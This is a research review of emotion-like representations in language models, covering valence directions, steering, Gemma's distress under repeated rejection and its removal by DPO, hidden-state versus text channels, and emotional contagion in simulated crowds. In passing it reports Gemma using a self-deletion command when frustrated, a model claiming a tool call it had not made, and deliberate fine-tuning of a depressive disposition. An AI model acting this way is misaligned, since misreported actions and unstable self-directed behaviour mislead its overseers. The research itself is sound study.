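
Post-training raised the valence correlation and lowered the arousal correlation at every size, but all the average changes were smaller than 0.15, the minimum Hollowell had set in advance for a change to count. Only 45 of the emotions had human ratings, so the test could easily miss a modest shift. Still, the results make it unlikely that post-training created the valence axis or substantially rearranged it. Google trained the two smaller models on the outputs of a larger one, so their pretraining involved more than human text. However, the 27-billion-parameter model, which Google trained from scratch, has the same valence axis.

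All of these studies used stories written by language models. In *Emotions Where Art Thou*, Reichman, Avsian and Heck (2025) tested whether the results carry over to human writing. They built emotion directions from synthetic sentences and compared them with directions from eight collections of human text, including tweets, Hindi short stories and German plays from the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries. In the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, the average cosine similarity was 0.84 for both English and other languages. In the post-trained version, it was 0.93 for English and 0.94 for other languages. The emotion directions therefore aren't specific to machine-written fiction. The higher figures after post-training are harder to interpret, since post-training may also make a model better adapted to synthetic prose.

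### How much of the concept is in the vocabulary

Hollowell also built emotion directions using only the fixed starting vectors that a model looks up for its tokens before the first layer, averaged over the same stories. The model has not yet combined any words, so "the dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog" have the same average. These directions still correlated with human valence ratings at 0.48 to 0.51 in all six models. The correlations for arousal were only 0.12 to 0.18, and none was significant. Much of the valence pattern is therefore present in the starting vectors, while arousal seems to need processing in context.

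Agreement between models may also be weaker evidence of a shared emotional structure than it seems, since the models could agree largely because they learned similar associations between words. Hollowell fitted a mapping from one model's emotion directions to another's, using four-fifths of the emotions, and tested it on the rest. For every pair of models, the typical held-out emotion landed closer to its own direction in the second model than to any of the other 170. But mappings between the directions built from starting vectors did even better, placing every held-out emotion correctly in every pair.

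The starting vectors are also learned during pretraining, and the layers above influence them. *World Properties without World Models* (Barenholtz, 2026) represented stories without using a language model. It used older word vectors such as GloVe, which are based on the words that appear near each word in a large body of text and stay the same in every context. The study averaged the word vectors in each story. A model had written the 709 stories to depict 12 emotions, with instructions not to name the emotion.

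On topics that Barenholtz had not used to build the directions, these averages separated each emotion from the others with an AUROC of 0.84 to 0.88. They picked the right emotion out of 12 for 41–51% of the stories, compared with 8.3% for a uniform guess. Even the vector for the emotion's name, without any stories, reached an AUROC of 0.75 to 0.80. When the name is banned, the stories still contain words that tend to accompany it. In a separate test on Reddit comments, removing every comment with an emotion word or synonym lowered the score by only about 0.01.

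This result is good evidence that training text can supply the concept of emotion. The way people use words already reflects how emotions are organised, and a system can learn that organisation by counting which words occur together, without ever acting or receiving a reward. The result also makes successful decoding weaker evidence of an affect-like state, since nobody would attribute such a state to a table of word vectors.

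Language models distinguish pain from intense positive experiences better than vocabulary alone does. Barenholtz's averaged word vectors separated descriptions of pain from control sentences with an AUROC of 0.85 to 0.88, but from descriptions of intense positive experiences with an AUROC of only 0.66 to 0.71. The language models that Tagliabue, Dung and Berg studied separated pain from both. Barenholtz's method also cannot test the steering results, because averaged word vectors produce no behaviour.

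### When steering starts to work

Another way to date a concept is to find when in training steering begins to work. A model may represent anger well before adding an anger direction changes its output. *How Does Controllability Emerge In Language Models During Pretraining?* (She, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested this on saved checkpoints of Crystal, an open model. The researchers gave each checkpoint a little dialogue training so that it could respond to prompts. They then extracted a direction for each of six emotions, added it to the top ten layers, and had ChatGPT score the emotion in the output.

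Steering towards anger had no notable effect until about 68% of the way through pretraining, when the effect rose sharply. The model could already express anger on request by then. Fear also became steerable fairly early, while sadness, surprise and disgust became steerable later, and steering towards them had only a weak effect. She and colleagues conclude that being steerable towards an emotion is a separate ability from expressing it.

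The late date may partly reflect the method. She and colleagues extracted a new direction at each checkpoint, and in the first half of pretraining the anger direction looked like noise. A better method might have found a usable direction earlier. They also used the same steering strength throughout, which would be relatively weaker if the activations grew during training and stronger if they shrank. The steering results come from a single training run of one model. Still, a concept can become readable from vocabulary at a different stage of training from when a direction for it can drive behaviour. A model's own choices may come to depend on valence even later, since Berg and Kaiser found this mainly after preference optimisation.

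### Distress in Gemma

The best evidence on dispositions comes from *Gemma Needs Help*. Soligo and colleagues gave nine models tasks and rejected every answer. The tasks included unsolvable number puzzles, factual questions such as the capital of France, and ordinary user requests. Claude Sonnet 4 then rated each reply from 0 (no negative emotion) to 10 (complete breakdown). In the eight-turn puzzle test, more than 70% of Gemma 3 27B's conversations reached 5 or higher, compared with less than 1% for every model outside Google's Gemma and Gemini families.

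The ratings measure explicit emotional language. A second judge, GPT-5-mini, gave ratings within one point of Claude's for 78% of a sample, so the scale is reasonably consistent. The scores are not always intuitive, however, and one reply that scored 0 includes the words "I feel terrible for leading you on a wild goose chase".

Base models aren't trained to take turns with a user, so they can't take this test in the same form. Soligo and colleagues instead gave each model the beginning of a reply and let it continue, a technique called prefilling. They took 20 frustrated replies from post-trained Gemma, half to puzzles and half to text questions. They cut each puzzle reply both 20 tokens in, while the tone was still neutral, and where the first emotional words appeared. They cut the text replies only at the second point. They used Claude to paraphrase the fragments, to reduce any advantage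 Gemma might get from its own style. The base and post-trained versions of Gemma 3, Qwen 2.5 and OLMo 3.1 then each wrote 50 continuations of every fragment.

The base models behaved similarly. On puzzles, none had an average score above 1.5. On text questions, their averages ranged from 1.5 to 2.3, and OLMo showed the most distress, with 14% of its continuations scoring 5 or more, compared with 8% for Gemma and 5% for Qwen. Post-training made the model families differ more. From the neutral openings, 6% of post-trained Gemma's continuations showed high frustration, compared with 2% for base Gemma and 0% for post-trained Qwen and OLMo.

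The difference between 6% and 2% is small, and it comes from only ten puzzle conversations, so one or two unusual ones could account for much of it. Claude also paraphrased only the last reply in each conversation. The earlier replies were in Gemma's own words, which may have made it easier for post-trained Gemma to continue in the same way. But that can't explain the most convincing part of the result, that post-trained Qwen and OLMo were calmer than their own base versions.

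It is still unknown which part of Gemma's post-training is responsible. Soligo thinks this is hard to determine without access to the training details, and suggests studying OLMo's post-training, which suppresses distress very well.

#### Removing the disposition

Soligo and colleagues first tried telling Gemma that it was naturally calm and that finding no solution also counted as a win. This reduced its average frustration score in three-turn conversations from 4.3 to 2, but 10.5% of replies still scored 5 or more. They then deleted the reassuring text from the conversations and paired 280 of the calmest replies with frustrated replies to the same puzzles. One pass of DPO on these pairs cut the share of high-frustration replies across all the tests from 35% to 0.3%.

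The training data contained only number puzzles, but the effect extended to text questions, hostile users and longer conversations. It also persisted when another model tried for up to 20 turns to provoke anger, fear, depression or frustration. Scores on tests of mathematics, reasoning and emotional understanding did not fall. Ordinary fine-tuning on 650 calm replies, however, did not reduce frustration, and a variant in the voice of an enthusiastic teacher slightly increased it.

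The success of DPO shows that a small amount of training can remove the disposition, but it does not show that similar training created it.

DPO also did not teach the model to recover. When Soligo and colleagues had the DPO-trained model continue a partly written, extremely frustrated reply, 38% of its continuations still scored 5 or more. This rate was lower than the original post-trained Gemma's but similar to the base model's, and no model in the test recovered consistently. DPO seems to have made the model much less likely to enter the state without removing its ability, learned in pretraining, to continue distressed text in a distressed way.

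A developer would also want to know whether DPO changed the state or only the wording. Soligo and colleagues offer two pieces of evidence that it changed more than the wording. First, DPO worked almost as well on layers 30 to 35 alone as on the whole model, but it did not work well enough on the last 20 layers alone. Those late layers should have been enough if the model only had to choose calmer words. Second, they measured how strongly activity in the middle layers was associated with about 1,200 emotion words while the original and retrained models processed the same frustrated conversation. In the original model, anger averaged 0.6 standard deviations above normal at the end of the first turn. In the retrained model, no negative emotion rose above 0.2.

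Because both models processed the same text, the difference can't come from the words they read. But a measure based on emotion words may partly reflect how likely the model is to produce those words next, which DPO had changed. Jhaveri and colleagues' own measure had shown no significant rise. The model's disposition to write distressed text is therefore well established, but the evidence for an internal state behind it is much weaker.

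#### What sets it off

Repeated failure alone did not provoke the distress. When Soligo and colleagues replaced the rejections with messages such as "Continue" and "Okay", the average score on unsolvable puzzles stayed at about 1.7. Gemma showed more distress when its own earlier replies remained in the conversation. When the researchers hid those replies but kept the rejections, the average rose only to 3.4, and about 14% of replies scored 5 or more by the fifth turn, compared with about 80% in the ordinary test. Putting the whole history into a single user message produced about as much frustration as the usual chat format.

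Shah's *Gemma Gets Help* extended the test to 20 turns and gave Gemma a command for deleting itself. By the last turn, Gemma had used the command in 49% of puzzle conversations. It almost never used it when the user accepted its answers instead of rejecting them. Shah also took conversations in which Gemma was already frustrated, rewrote all its earlier replies to be calm, and resumed the rejections. Frustration returned to a score of 5 or more within five to seven turns.

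Shah concludes that the history does not store the frustration and that the model regenerates it whenever it faces repeated rejection. The first claim goes too far, because the rejections were still in the history. But the result shows that Gemma was not merely imitating its own distressed prose. Its earlier replies amplify the reaction, but the rejections can restart it without them, as one would expect of a disposition.

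Shah then removed most of the disposition by fine-tuning Gemma on example answers, the general approach that had failed for Soligo and colleagues. Each example paired a frustrating conversation with a target reply, usually the calm one that Gemma gives when asked the same question alone. After training on 1,868 such examples, no reply at turn 20 scored 5 or more. The earlier attempt may have failed because its calm examples came from conversations that had been calm throughout, so none showed a calm reply after a conversation had gone badly.

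In *failing to ragebait the new gemma*, Dhoot and Shah report that Gemma 4 grows somewhat more frustrated under repeated rejection, but far less than Google's previous generation, Gemma 3, and never deletes itself. When they replaced Gemma 4's first six replies with frustrated ones, its frustration scores dropped sharply in the replies that followed, whereas Gemma 3 stayed frustrated. So language models are not inherently unable to recover. Dhoot and Shah do not know what changed between the generations. They also found that Gemma 4's written reasoning stayed dispassionate while its replies became more frustrated in tone, although that comparison is highly uncertain.

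### Creating a disposition by fine-tuning

Comparing finished models shows that post-training matters, but not what kind of training produces a negative disposition. Milano and Marocco (2026) deliberately created one in *Modeling Pathology-Like Behavioral Patterns in Language Models Through Behavioral Fine-Tuning*. Each of their 1,000 training examples described an everyday situation, such as an invitation to a party, and offered four responses, two healthy and two typical of depression. The model had to output only the number of a depressive response, so it was not trained to imitate depressive monologues.

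They then gave the model items from the Beck Depression Inventory, a clinical questionnaire that was not in the training data, and measured how much probability it placed on the depressive answers. The average was 0.88 for Qwen 2.5 14B and 0.13 for a version they had trained to choose the healthy responses. Because the two versions were trained in opposite directions, the gap probably overstates how much depressive training changes an ordinary model.

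The questionnaire also resembles the training task in that both involve choosing a numbered option, so a model that had only learned to pick the gloomiest option would score highly. Completing open-ended sentences is a better test because its format differs from that of the training task. After "I feel", the healthy version's most likely word was "grateful", with a probability of 0.40. The depressive version's most likely words were "tired", "sad" and "nothing", with probabilities of only 0.04 to 0.08. The two versions also differed more on ten personal prompts like this one than on factual prompts such as "The capital of France is".

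Milano and Marocco trained three further versions to find out whether the effect was specific to depression.

| Qwen 2.5 14B trained to choose | Depressive answers | Paranoid answers |
|---|---|---|
| Healthy responses | 0.13 | 0.15 |
| Depressive responses | 0.88 | 0.26 |
| Paranoid responses | 0.23 | 0.92 |
| Generally negative responses | 0.82 | 0.66 |
| Random responses | 0.32 | 0.36 |

Training a model on generally negative choices raised its depressive answers almost as much as training it on depressive choices, and the confidence intervals overlap widely. The depressive score alone therefore doesn't show anything more specific than negativity. The evidence for a more specific effect is that the model trained on depressive choices gave few paranoid answers, and the model trained on paranoid choices gave few depressive ones.

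This is direct evidence that training on choices alone can produce a lasting negative disposition that extends to new questions and to free text. A developer could conceivably do the same by accident, for example by rewarding an agent for giving up early. But Milano and Marocco did not examine the model's activations, so their result may involve an affect-like state or only a changed habit of answering. Applying an existing valence probe to the retrained models would be a fairly easy way to find out.

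### The missing pretraining experiment

None of these studies changes the emotional content of the pretraining data. A study that did so would pretrain two models that differ only in the amount of emotional text in their training data, then measure both the concept and the disposition in each. No published study appears to have done this.

The nearest precedent, *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), tested the effect of a different kind of text, discussion of AI. It used a list of terms to remove this text from the data, then trained models from scratch on 500 billion tokens of general web text and a further 50 billion of higher-quality text. Models that had seen the ordinary discussion of AI showed more misaligned behaviour than models that had not. Adding synthetic stories of well-behaved AI systems, at about 1% of the training data, reduced misaligned behaviour much more than filtering out the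 negative material. Pretraining text can therefore shape a model's later behaviour, at least when the text describes AI systems behaving that way.

Emotion would be harder to filter. Barenholtz's results suggest that filtering by a list of emotion words would miss most of the emotional signal, because it is in the surrounding vocabulary. Labelling whole documents by emotion would catch more of it, and *Emotion is Not Just a Label* (2026) has surveyed the emotional content of 10 million web documents. But removing every emotional document would also remove most fiction and personal writing. If the resulting model showed less distress, the cause might be that it understood people less well.

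A narrower experiment would leave emotion in the data and rewrite only the passages in which someone fails and becomes distraught, so that they fail and carry on. A model trained on the rewritten text and one trained on the original should both still have a valence axis. They would need the same post-training, because the differences between Gemma, Qwen and OLMo appeared only at that stage. If the model trained on the rewritten text was calmer after repeated rejection, the tendency to become distressed would have come at least partly from what people wrote about failure. Apertus would suit a small trial because its developers have released its training data and code.

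A more radical approach is to study agents that never learned human language. *Emergent Language as an Approach to Conscious AI* (2026) says the origin of emotion concepts in language models is ambiguous, because human language is full of emotional vocabulary and a model may only be reproducing its regularities. The paper's agents learned to communicate from scratch, so they had no human descriptions of inner life to copy. They developed a way to detect mismatches in the echo of their own signals, and disabling the echo confirmed that the mechanism depended on it. This is a simple form of self-monitoring, still far from fear or distress.

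## Separating what the words carry from what hidden computation carries

An agent that keeps failing a test might write in its log that the code is hopeless, then give up on an unrelated file an hour later. Either a lingering affect-like state or the log itself could explain this. The log entry is still in the context, and the model may respond to it as it would if a colleague had written it.

Steering experiments have the same ambiguity. *One Token Can Be Enough* (2026) reports that brief steering can change a model's behaviour long after the steering stops, including how the model formats its final answer after reasoning. The paper leaves open whether steering creates a lasting internal state or the words written under steering carry the effect forward.

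Whether an influence is carried by the words or by hidden computation determines whether it can spread between agents. Agents ordinarily exchange only text, and the recipient builds its own KV cache from the words it receives. The same thing happens within a single agent when software replaces a long history with a summary and the model continues from that. Influence carried by the visible words can survive both steps, but influence carried only in the cache is lost unless the system passes on the cache itself.

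### Two zones and a choice

Berg and Kaiser measured both channels in seven open models. For each model, they built a valence direction from short first-person passages written by Claude. The passages depicted four positive states (contentment, absorption in a task, relief and serenity) and four negative ones (distress, frustration, weariness and dread).

In each session, the model makes six visits to each of two zones with arbitrary names, such as Zone N1 and Zone W6, and writes a few sentences about its "present experience" there. Berg and Kaiser pick one zone at random and steer the model along the valence direction only during visits to that zone. Finally, with steering off throughout, they ask the model to name the zone in which it will continue.

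The full dose is the strongest dose that still leaves a model's writing coherent. It is 30% of the typical length of the model's activations in OLMo-2-32B, the study's main model, and ranges from 15% in Gemma 3 27B to 70% in Mistral Small 24B. In one session with full negative steering, OLMo chose the unsteered Zone W6, which had music and laughter, over Zone N1, which it described as silent, isolated and terrifying.

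Berg and Kaiser record how strongly the model leans towards a zone as well as which one it names. Their choice margin is

m = log p_S − log p_U

Here p_S is the probability the model gives to the name of the steered zone, and p_U is the probability it gives to the other name. A margin of zero means the two names are equally likely. The margin is measured in nats, and each additional nat multiplies the odds in favour of the steered zone by about 2.7. Because the steered zone is chosen at random, the average margin without steering should be zero.

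They calculate this margin twice for each transcript, once with the original cache and once with a reprocessed cache. The original cache comes from the session, so it contains the results of the steered computation. To make the reprocessed cache, they run the same tokens through the model again with steering off. Only the words can still carry the effect in the reprocessed cache, so its margin measures the text channel. Subtracting that margin from the one with the original cache gives the hidden-state channel.

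In 300 OLMo sessions, more positive steering produced more pleasant descriptions and a stronger preference for the steered zone. The descriptions alone made the model favour that zone, and keeping the original cache strengthened the preference.

### Holding the words fixed

In these sessions the words and the hidden state always matched, since steering had produced both. The model might have chosen a zone because its description fit the stored computation, in which case the hidden effect would depend on the steered text. Berg and Kaiser therefore ran a second experiment in which the model wrote all twelve passages without steering. They then ran the finished transcript through the model again, adding the valence direction only during the visits to one zone. The visible tokens were the same at every dose, and steering was off when the model chose.

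In one such session, OLMo had described Zone W6 as warm and fragrant and Zone H0 as clinical. Without steering, the margin in favour of W6 was 1.78 nats, so the model was about six times as likely to name W6 as H0. With positive steering during the W6 passages, the margin was 3.53 nats, which made W6 about 34 times as likely. The model chose W6 in both cases, so a large change in the margin need not change the answer. If the two zones had started level, the same 1.75-nat shift would have raised the probability of W6 from 50% to about 85%.

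Steering at the middle layer changes the keys and values that later layers compute for the passage, and the effect reaches the choice through attention to them. *KV Cache Steering for Controlling Frozen LLMs* (2025) uses the same route to guide a model's output, editing stored keys and values once before the model starts to write. Berg and Kaiser combined steered keys with unsteered values, and unsteered keys with steered values. Keys accounted for most of the effect in Llama 3.1 8B, values accounted for most of it in Qwen3 14B, and both contributed in OLMo.

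Across 160 fixed-text sessions, OLMo's preference for the steered zone again rose with the dose, by about as much as the hidden-state effect in the first design. The hidden state could even outweigh favourable descriptions in the text. When Berg and Kaiser took transcripts written under positive steering and reprocessed them with negative steering, the preference could reverse.

In another version without the passages, the models saw only the name of each zone, followed by an empty reply. Steering during those few tokens still moved the choice in the expected direction in all seven models.

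### Ruling out other effects of steering

Because any large disturbance might affect the cache, Berg and Kaiser compared the valence direction with random directions of the same length, using 24 of them in the fixed-text design. In OLMo, the random directions had much smaller effects, centred near zero. Random directions have little meaning in a model, however, so they also built directions for indoor versus outdoor, large versus small, and fast versus slow. In the five models with a clear valence effect, these directions shifted the choice less than valence did. Some shifted it the same way whether they were added or subtracted, which suggests a general tendency to avoid steered zones. The effect of valence reversed most clearly when the sign changed.

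Steering might also make a zone's name more prominent, so that the model repeats it regardless of the question. To check this, Berg and Kaiser asked which zone the model would avoid. The effect reversed in every model that had shown one under the original question, as expected if steering changed how good or bad the zone seemed. To test whether steering changed what the model remembered about a zone, they also asked it to reproduce the first passage word for word. Accuracy stayed broadly stable in five models but fell at high doses in Gemma and Mistral, so a general loss of information remains possible in those two.

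The hidden-state effect was robust in five of the seven models: OLMo-2-32B, Qwen2.5 32B, Qwen3 14B, Mistral Small 24B and Llama 3.1 8B. It was not robust in Qwen3 32B or Gemma 3 27B. In all seven models, averaging the "continue" answers with the reversed "avoid" answers gives a larger effect than any random direction does. But in Qwen3 32B the effect comes entirely from the "avoid" question, and in Gemma it shrinks at the highest doses.

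Soligo and colleagues found Gemma 3 27B very prone to distressed language. Its weak result here suggests that a model can express distress without having a strong hidden-state channel, although the result may also reflect Gemma's dose, which was the smallest relative to its activations.

### Whose state the model acts on

In all these sessions the model itself visits the zones, so it might store something like "I felt bad there" or "that is a bad place". Berg and Kaiser tried to separate the two by rewriting the transcripts so that a person called Maya makes the visits. They steered the model only during the passages about the visits, then asked it for its own choice. They divided the effect of steering during Maya's visits by the effect of steering during the model's own visits.

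| Question to the model | OLMo-2-32B | Qwen2.5 32B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continue and leave, combined | 1.08 | 1.01 | 0.99 |
| Continue only | 0.93 | 0.73 | 0.89 |
| Leave only | 1.12 | 1.08 | 1.05 |
| Being sent to a zone, combined | 1.11 | 1.20 | 0.69 |

A ratio of 1 means that Maya's visits mattered as much as the model's own. The combined measure is very close to 1 in all three models. The other wordings raise the ratio in some cases and lower it in others, and no model consistently gives more weight to its own visits.

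A stricter version put both visitors in the same conversation, each visiting each zone three times. Here the model's own visits did count for somewhat more in its own choice, with corresponding ratios of 0.88 in OLMo and 0.80 in Qwen2.5. When the model had to predict Maya's choice, her visits counted for more. In OLMo, random directions showed the same asymmetry, so part of it is probably a general tendency to give more weight to the visits of whoever is choosing.

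The model also had to predict which zone Sam, who had never been to either, would choose. Steering shifted these predictions at least as much as it shifted the model's own preference. Sam had no reason to prefer either zone, so the model seems to treat the stored valence as a fact about the place that anyone would act on. Berg and Kaiser compare this with conditioned place preference in animals, in which a state becomes attached to the place where it occurred. Unlike in animals, the effect in the models hardly depends on who was there.

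The bad zone therefore puts the model off that zone specifically, which is closer to what research on human judgement calls integral affect than to a mood. The choice margin couldn't detect a general mood, because a state that made both zones equally unattractive would leave the difference between them unchanged. To test for incidental affect, an experimenter would have to steer the model during the zone passages and then ask it to judge something unrelated to either zone.

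### How preference training strengthens both channels

Berg and Kaiser measured the effect at four checkpoints of OLMo-2-32B: the base model, the model after supervised fine-tuning, after DPO, and after a final round of reinforcement learning. Each checkpoint processed the same transcripts, which the finished model had written under steering. The hidden-state effect was nearly absent in the base model and still small after supervised fine-tuning. It approached its final size after DPO and fell slightly after reinforcement learning. The results were essentially the same when they built a separate valence direction for each checkpoint.

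The influence of the text channel grew in the same way. In the base model, even openly frightening or cheerful descriptions had little influence on the choice. The larger increase came after supervised fine-tuning, which should already have removed most of a base model's difficulty with questions in a chat format. That difficulty might explain the weak influence in the base model, but it probably doesn't explain the larger increase. DPO trains on comparisons of better and worse answers, which may link an existing representation of good and bad to choice in general. If so, DPO would also make an agent more responsive to the emotional tone of text, including text from other agents. The evidence comes from a single family of models.

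### Removing a negative state

Choosing between zones carries no penalty for the model and doesn't change its current state. In another experiment, Berg and Kaiser let OLMo-2-32B turn its own steering on or off. They told the model that they were applying an "adjustment" to its processing, without saying what it did, and had it write two replies under steering. Then, for eight more rounds, they gave it one tool that applied the adjustment and another that cleared it. From the second of these rounds on, the steering returned unless the model used a tool to change it.

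The model cleared full-strength negative steering on about 35% of turns and half-strength negative steering on about 21%. It cleared positive steering on 4–5% of turns and steering in random directions on about 7%. It did little to seek a positive state. In conversations with full positive steering, it applied the adjustment at the first opportunity 13.5% of the time, compared with 10% without steering, a difference that chance could easily explain.

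Individual tool calls are hard to interpret. In one example, the model wrote that as an AI it had no personal experiences, and in the same turn it called the tool that removed the negative steering. This fits Ferrara's finding that models act on an injected pain direction they fail to report. In another example, the model claimed to have used a tool before it had done so, then described the scenario as hypothetical. The evidence is the difference in rates between conditions, with 200 conversations in each.

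Those rates also don't show which channel the model used. It could read its own replies from earlier steered turns, the cache held traces of those turns, and steering was usually still active when it decided whether to clear the adjustment. A control modelled on the zone experiment would give an unsteered model the same transcript and tools. If that model cleared the adjustment just as often, the words in the transcript would be enough to explain the behaviour.

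### How long a trace lasts

The zone sessions show that a trace can survive several later turns. Sauers and colleagues (2026), cited by Berg and Kaiser, found that brief steering can leave emotion-related traces in a model's activations hundreds of tokens later.

Emotion that a user expresses can remain detectable for a similar length of time without steering. In *Decoding Emotion in the Deep*, Zhang and Zhong (2025) gave two small models emotional messages and trained a classifier to recover each message's emotion from activations during the reply. They tested positions up to 400 tokens into the reply. Anger and fear remained detectable longest, while joy and surprise faded much faster.

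This does not separate what the words carry from what hidden computation carries. A model that answers an angry user may write in a soothing tone for several paragraphs, and the classifier could recognise the user's anger from that tone. Zhang and Zhong suggest that the signal persists so long because a trained assistant keeps up a calming or sympathetic tone. Running each reply through the model again without the user's message would show how much of the signal comes from the reply's own words.

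The hidden-state channel can also carry information other than valence. *Latent Introspection* injected nine concepts, including love, fear and death but also bread and programming, while the model built the cache for an earlier turn. When the prompt included a document explaining how a model might access its earlier states, the probability that the model reported an injection was 0.8% without an injection and 39.9% with one. Random noise of the same size had almost no effect. Under the best prompt for naming the concept, readings from a late layer identified death 89% of the time and programming 99.9%, but never cats or bread. A surviving trace of fear may therefore reflect only the topic, and a test like the choice between zones is needed to show that its valence matters.

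Some of the traces that steering leaves in the cache barely affect later tokens. In *VERS*, Vitenko (2026) steered a small reasoning model at paragraph breaks to make it double-check its work less often. The steering vector was as long as the activation, making the steering much stronger than Berg and Kaiser's, and it shortened answers to school mathematics problems by 45.8%. Vitenko then ran 789 steered answers through the model again, with and without the steering. The traces left in the cache changed 99.1% of later token probabilities by less than 20%, so the shortening must have come mainly from the immediate push at each break and from the words that followed.

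The two results are compatible. Vitenko changed isolated tokens and looked at ordinary later text, most of which is easy to predict from the preceding words. Berg and Kaiser changed every token of a visit and then asked about the place visited, which made those tokens relevant to the answer. A hidden trace may have little influence until a question causes the model to attend to it. An agent would face such a question when reviewing its own earlier work or deciding whether to return to a task that went badly.

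### States that nobody injected

Without steering, the text determines the cache, so Berg and Kaiser's measure of the hidden-state channel would be zero. Their result shows that a model can store valence while reading and use it later.

In ordinary use, an agent may react to an event when it first reads about it and later rely on that stored reaction instead of evaluating the event again. Another agent that receives only a summary will form its own reaction, which may differ because it lacks the rest of the history. Experiments on contagion between agents therefore have to measure the recipient's state rather than infer it from the sender's.

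Steering can also exaggerate how much of this happens naturally, because researchers choose its strength and naturally occurring states appear to be weaker than steered ones. Berg and Kaiser partly address this problem by testing weaker steering. In OLMo, Qwen3 14B and Llama, they still detected an effect on choice after six exposures at one thirty-second of full strength, about 1–2% of the typical length of the activations. But a natural state may not resemble a weak version of the steering vector. Venkatesh found that smaller models represent good and bad news at different depths, whereas Berg and Kaiser inject a single direction at the middle layer. Steering towards dread during a description of a pleasant room also creates a mismatch between words and hidden state that ordinary reading would rarely produce.

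An experiment is possible without steering, because each token's cache entries depend on everything before it. *KVEraser* (2026) reports that deleting a passage from the cache therefore leaves the entries for later tokens "contaminated" by the deleted passage. A system that removes an upsetting message from an agent's context but reuses the rest of the cache could leave a trace of the message that isn't visible in the remaining text.

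Researchers could create this situation by giving a model a distressing message followed by a long neutral document, then deleting the message's entries from the cache and keeping the document's. They would compare the result with a cache recomputed from the document alone. *Memory as a cache* (2026) points out that hiding a text's entries does not give the state of a model that never read it, so hiding the message's entries would not be an adequate substitute for recomputing. The experiment would also need a version in which a calm message reports the same facts, because the document's entries could retain those facts as well as the message's emotional tone. If the model judged differently after the distressing version than after the calm one, a natural state would have influenced it through the hidden-state channel.

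## Testing whether a state passes from one agent to another

Suppose one agent hands a half-finished repair to another with the note "I've tried everything and this build is hopeless." The second agent may reply in the same gloomy style. Its activations may shift along a negative valence direction and stay shifted when it moves on to other text. It may grade an unrelated essay more harshly later. These are three separate findings, though researchers call all of them "contagion". A model can imitate gloom on request, and steering Claude towards desperation changed its behaviour while its text stayed composed.

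Agents that exchange only messages can affect each other only through text. Berg and Kaiser tested this channel with a model reading its own descriptions. Researchers studying interacting agents have mostly measured tone, or numbers that a model writes to describe a state, and have rarely looked inside the model that receives the message.

### Alarm in a simulated crowd

Durupinar's crowd simulation gives the most detailed picture of how alarm might spread, but its architecture supplies the state that spreads. Each agent has a personality described in its prompt, notes on six recent events, and a stored valence and arousal between −1 and 1. About every three seconds, a language model, usually Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, appraises the scene along with these stored numbers. It returns a target valence and arousal and chooses the agent's facial expression, gesture, sound and way of moving. The program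 then moves each stored value halfway to its target:

new value = ½ × old value + ½ × target

Each appraisal moves an agent's valence halfway to its target. If the target is −0.6, an agent at 0 moves to −0.3, and a second identical appraisal takes it to −0.45. The state lasts partly because of this rule, and the model uses it because the prompt includes it. Durupinar measures these stored numbers and the expressions the model selects, but not the model's activations or its behaviour on an unrelated task.

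Durupinar tested how alarm spreads by placing 26 agents in an 80-metre lane, with four panicked agents at one end. An agent counted as alarmed when its valence was negative and its arousal was above 0.35. Alarm moved along the lane at about one metre per second and weakened with distance. Within 12 metres of the panicked group, 97% of agents became alarmed at some point. In the next four 12-metre bands, 69%, 31%, 21% and 15% did.

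Durupinar then repeated the test while hiding some or all of the neighbours' expressions.

| What agents could perceive of their neighbours | Share of appraisals in which an agent was alarmed |
|---|---|
| All cues | 60% |
| Voices only | 48% |
| Gestures only | 31% |
| Movement only | 17% |
| Faces only | 16% |
| No cues | 9% |

Most of the alarm therefore depended on what agents perceived. Voices had the largest effect mainly because they reach agents who are looking the other way. Comparing gestures with faces is more informative, because an agent has to be looking at a neighbour to notice either. Agents who saw an alarmed gesture were alarmed themselves 80% of the time, compared with 60% for those who saw a fearful face. In their logged reasoning, agents tended to treat a fearful face as someone else's private feeling, and a neighbour pointing or shielding themselves as evidence of a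 threat. Much of the alarm may therefore have spread as information about danger.

In a simulated evacuation where agents gathered outside the building, the share of alarmed agents rose from 5% to 47% within 20 seconds, then settled at about 22%. Individual runs ended between 0% and 76%, so the evidence that alarm persists is stronger than the evidence for how many agents stay alarmed. Durupinar compares the pattern to an infection that people can catch repeatedly, because neighbours can alarm an agent again after it has calmed down. The fitted models provided no evidence that a critical mass of agents must be frightened before alarm spreads.

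The evidence that neighbours cause an agent's alarm is weaker in the evacuation than in the lane. In a shorter version of the evacuation, a neighbour's alarm predicted the next change in an agent's state, but the link disappeared once Durupinar adjusted for differences between runs and for the trend over time within each run. In a quiet plaza, where alarm was rare, the link remained after the same adjustments. Agents in an evacuation all face the same emergency, so they can become alarmed together without affecting one another.

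This may also help to explain why calm agents had little influence. Durupinar replaced four of the 24 agents in the evacuation with calm, organised and outgoing ones, which called out reassurance at every appraisal. The share of appraisals in which the other agents visibly showed alarm fell from 46% to 31%, but the share in which they were alarmed fell only from 77% to 69%. Durupinar suggests that the model gives alarming cues more weight than reassuring ones. The setting probably contributed too, since a moderately neurotic crowd was alarmed in 83% of its appraisals even when no agent started out panicked. The calm agents therefore had to counteract the effect of the emergency itself as well as that of their neighbours.

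The spread also depended on the language model. When Durupinar used OpenAI's older GPT-4o mini in the lane, no agent outside the panicked group became alarmed in any of 20 runs. The panicked agents showed alarm in only 3% of appraisals, compared with 98% under Gemini, so the others had almost nothing to react to. In separate tests of single appraisals, GPT-4o mini rated an alarmed crowd as strongly unpleasant, so the other agents might have become alarmed if the panicked group had shown more alarm.

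### When models only talk

Conversations between agents with no stored mood are closer to how working agents interact. Fazzi, Hinge and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Get Too Excited*, had two copies of a model talk for 20 rounds, one playing a very cheerful character and the other a very unhappy one. A text classifier scored the valence of each message. Over ten conversations, the average gap between the characters shrank from 2.0 points to 0.2 in Llama 3, from 2.0 to 0.4 in Llama 3.2 and from 2.2 to 0.2 in Gemma 2. In Mistral it shrank only from 1.9 to 1.4.

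This measures tone, and even the tone may not have passed from one speaker to the other. Models told to be negative often wrote much more positively than instructed, so an unhappy character might have drifted towards the model's usual pleasant manner with any partner. Pairing the character with a partner that follows a neutral script for all 20 rounds would show how much of the change comes from drift.

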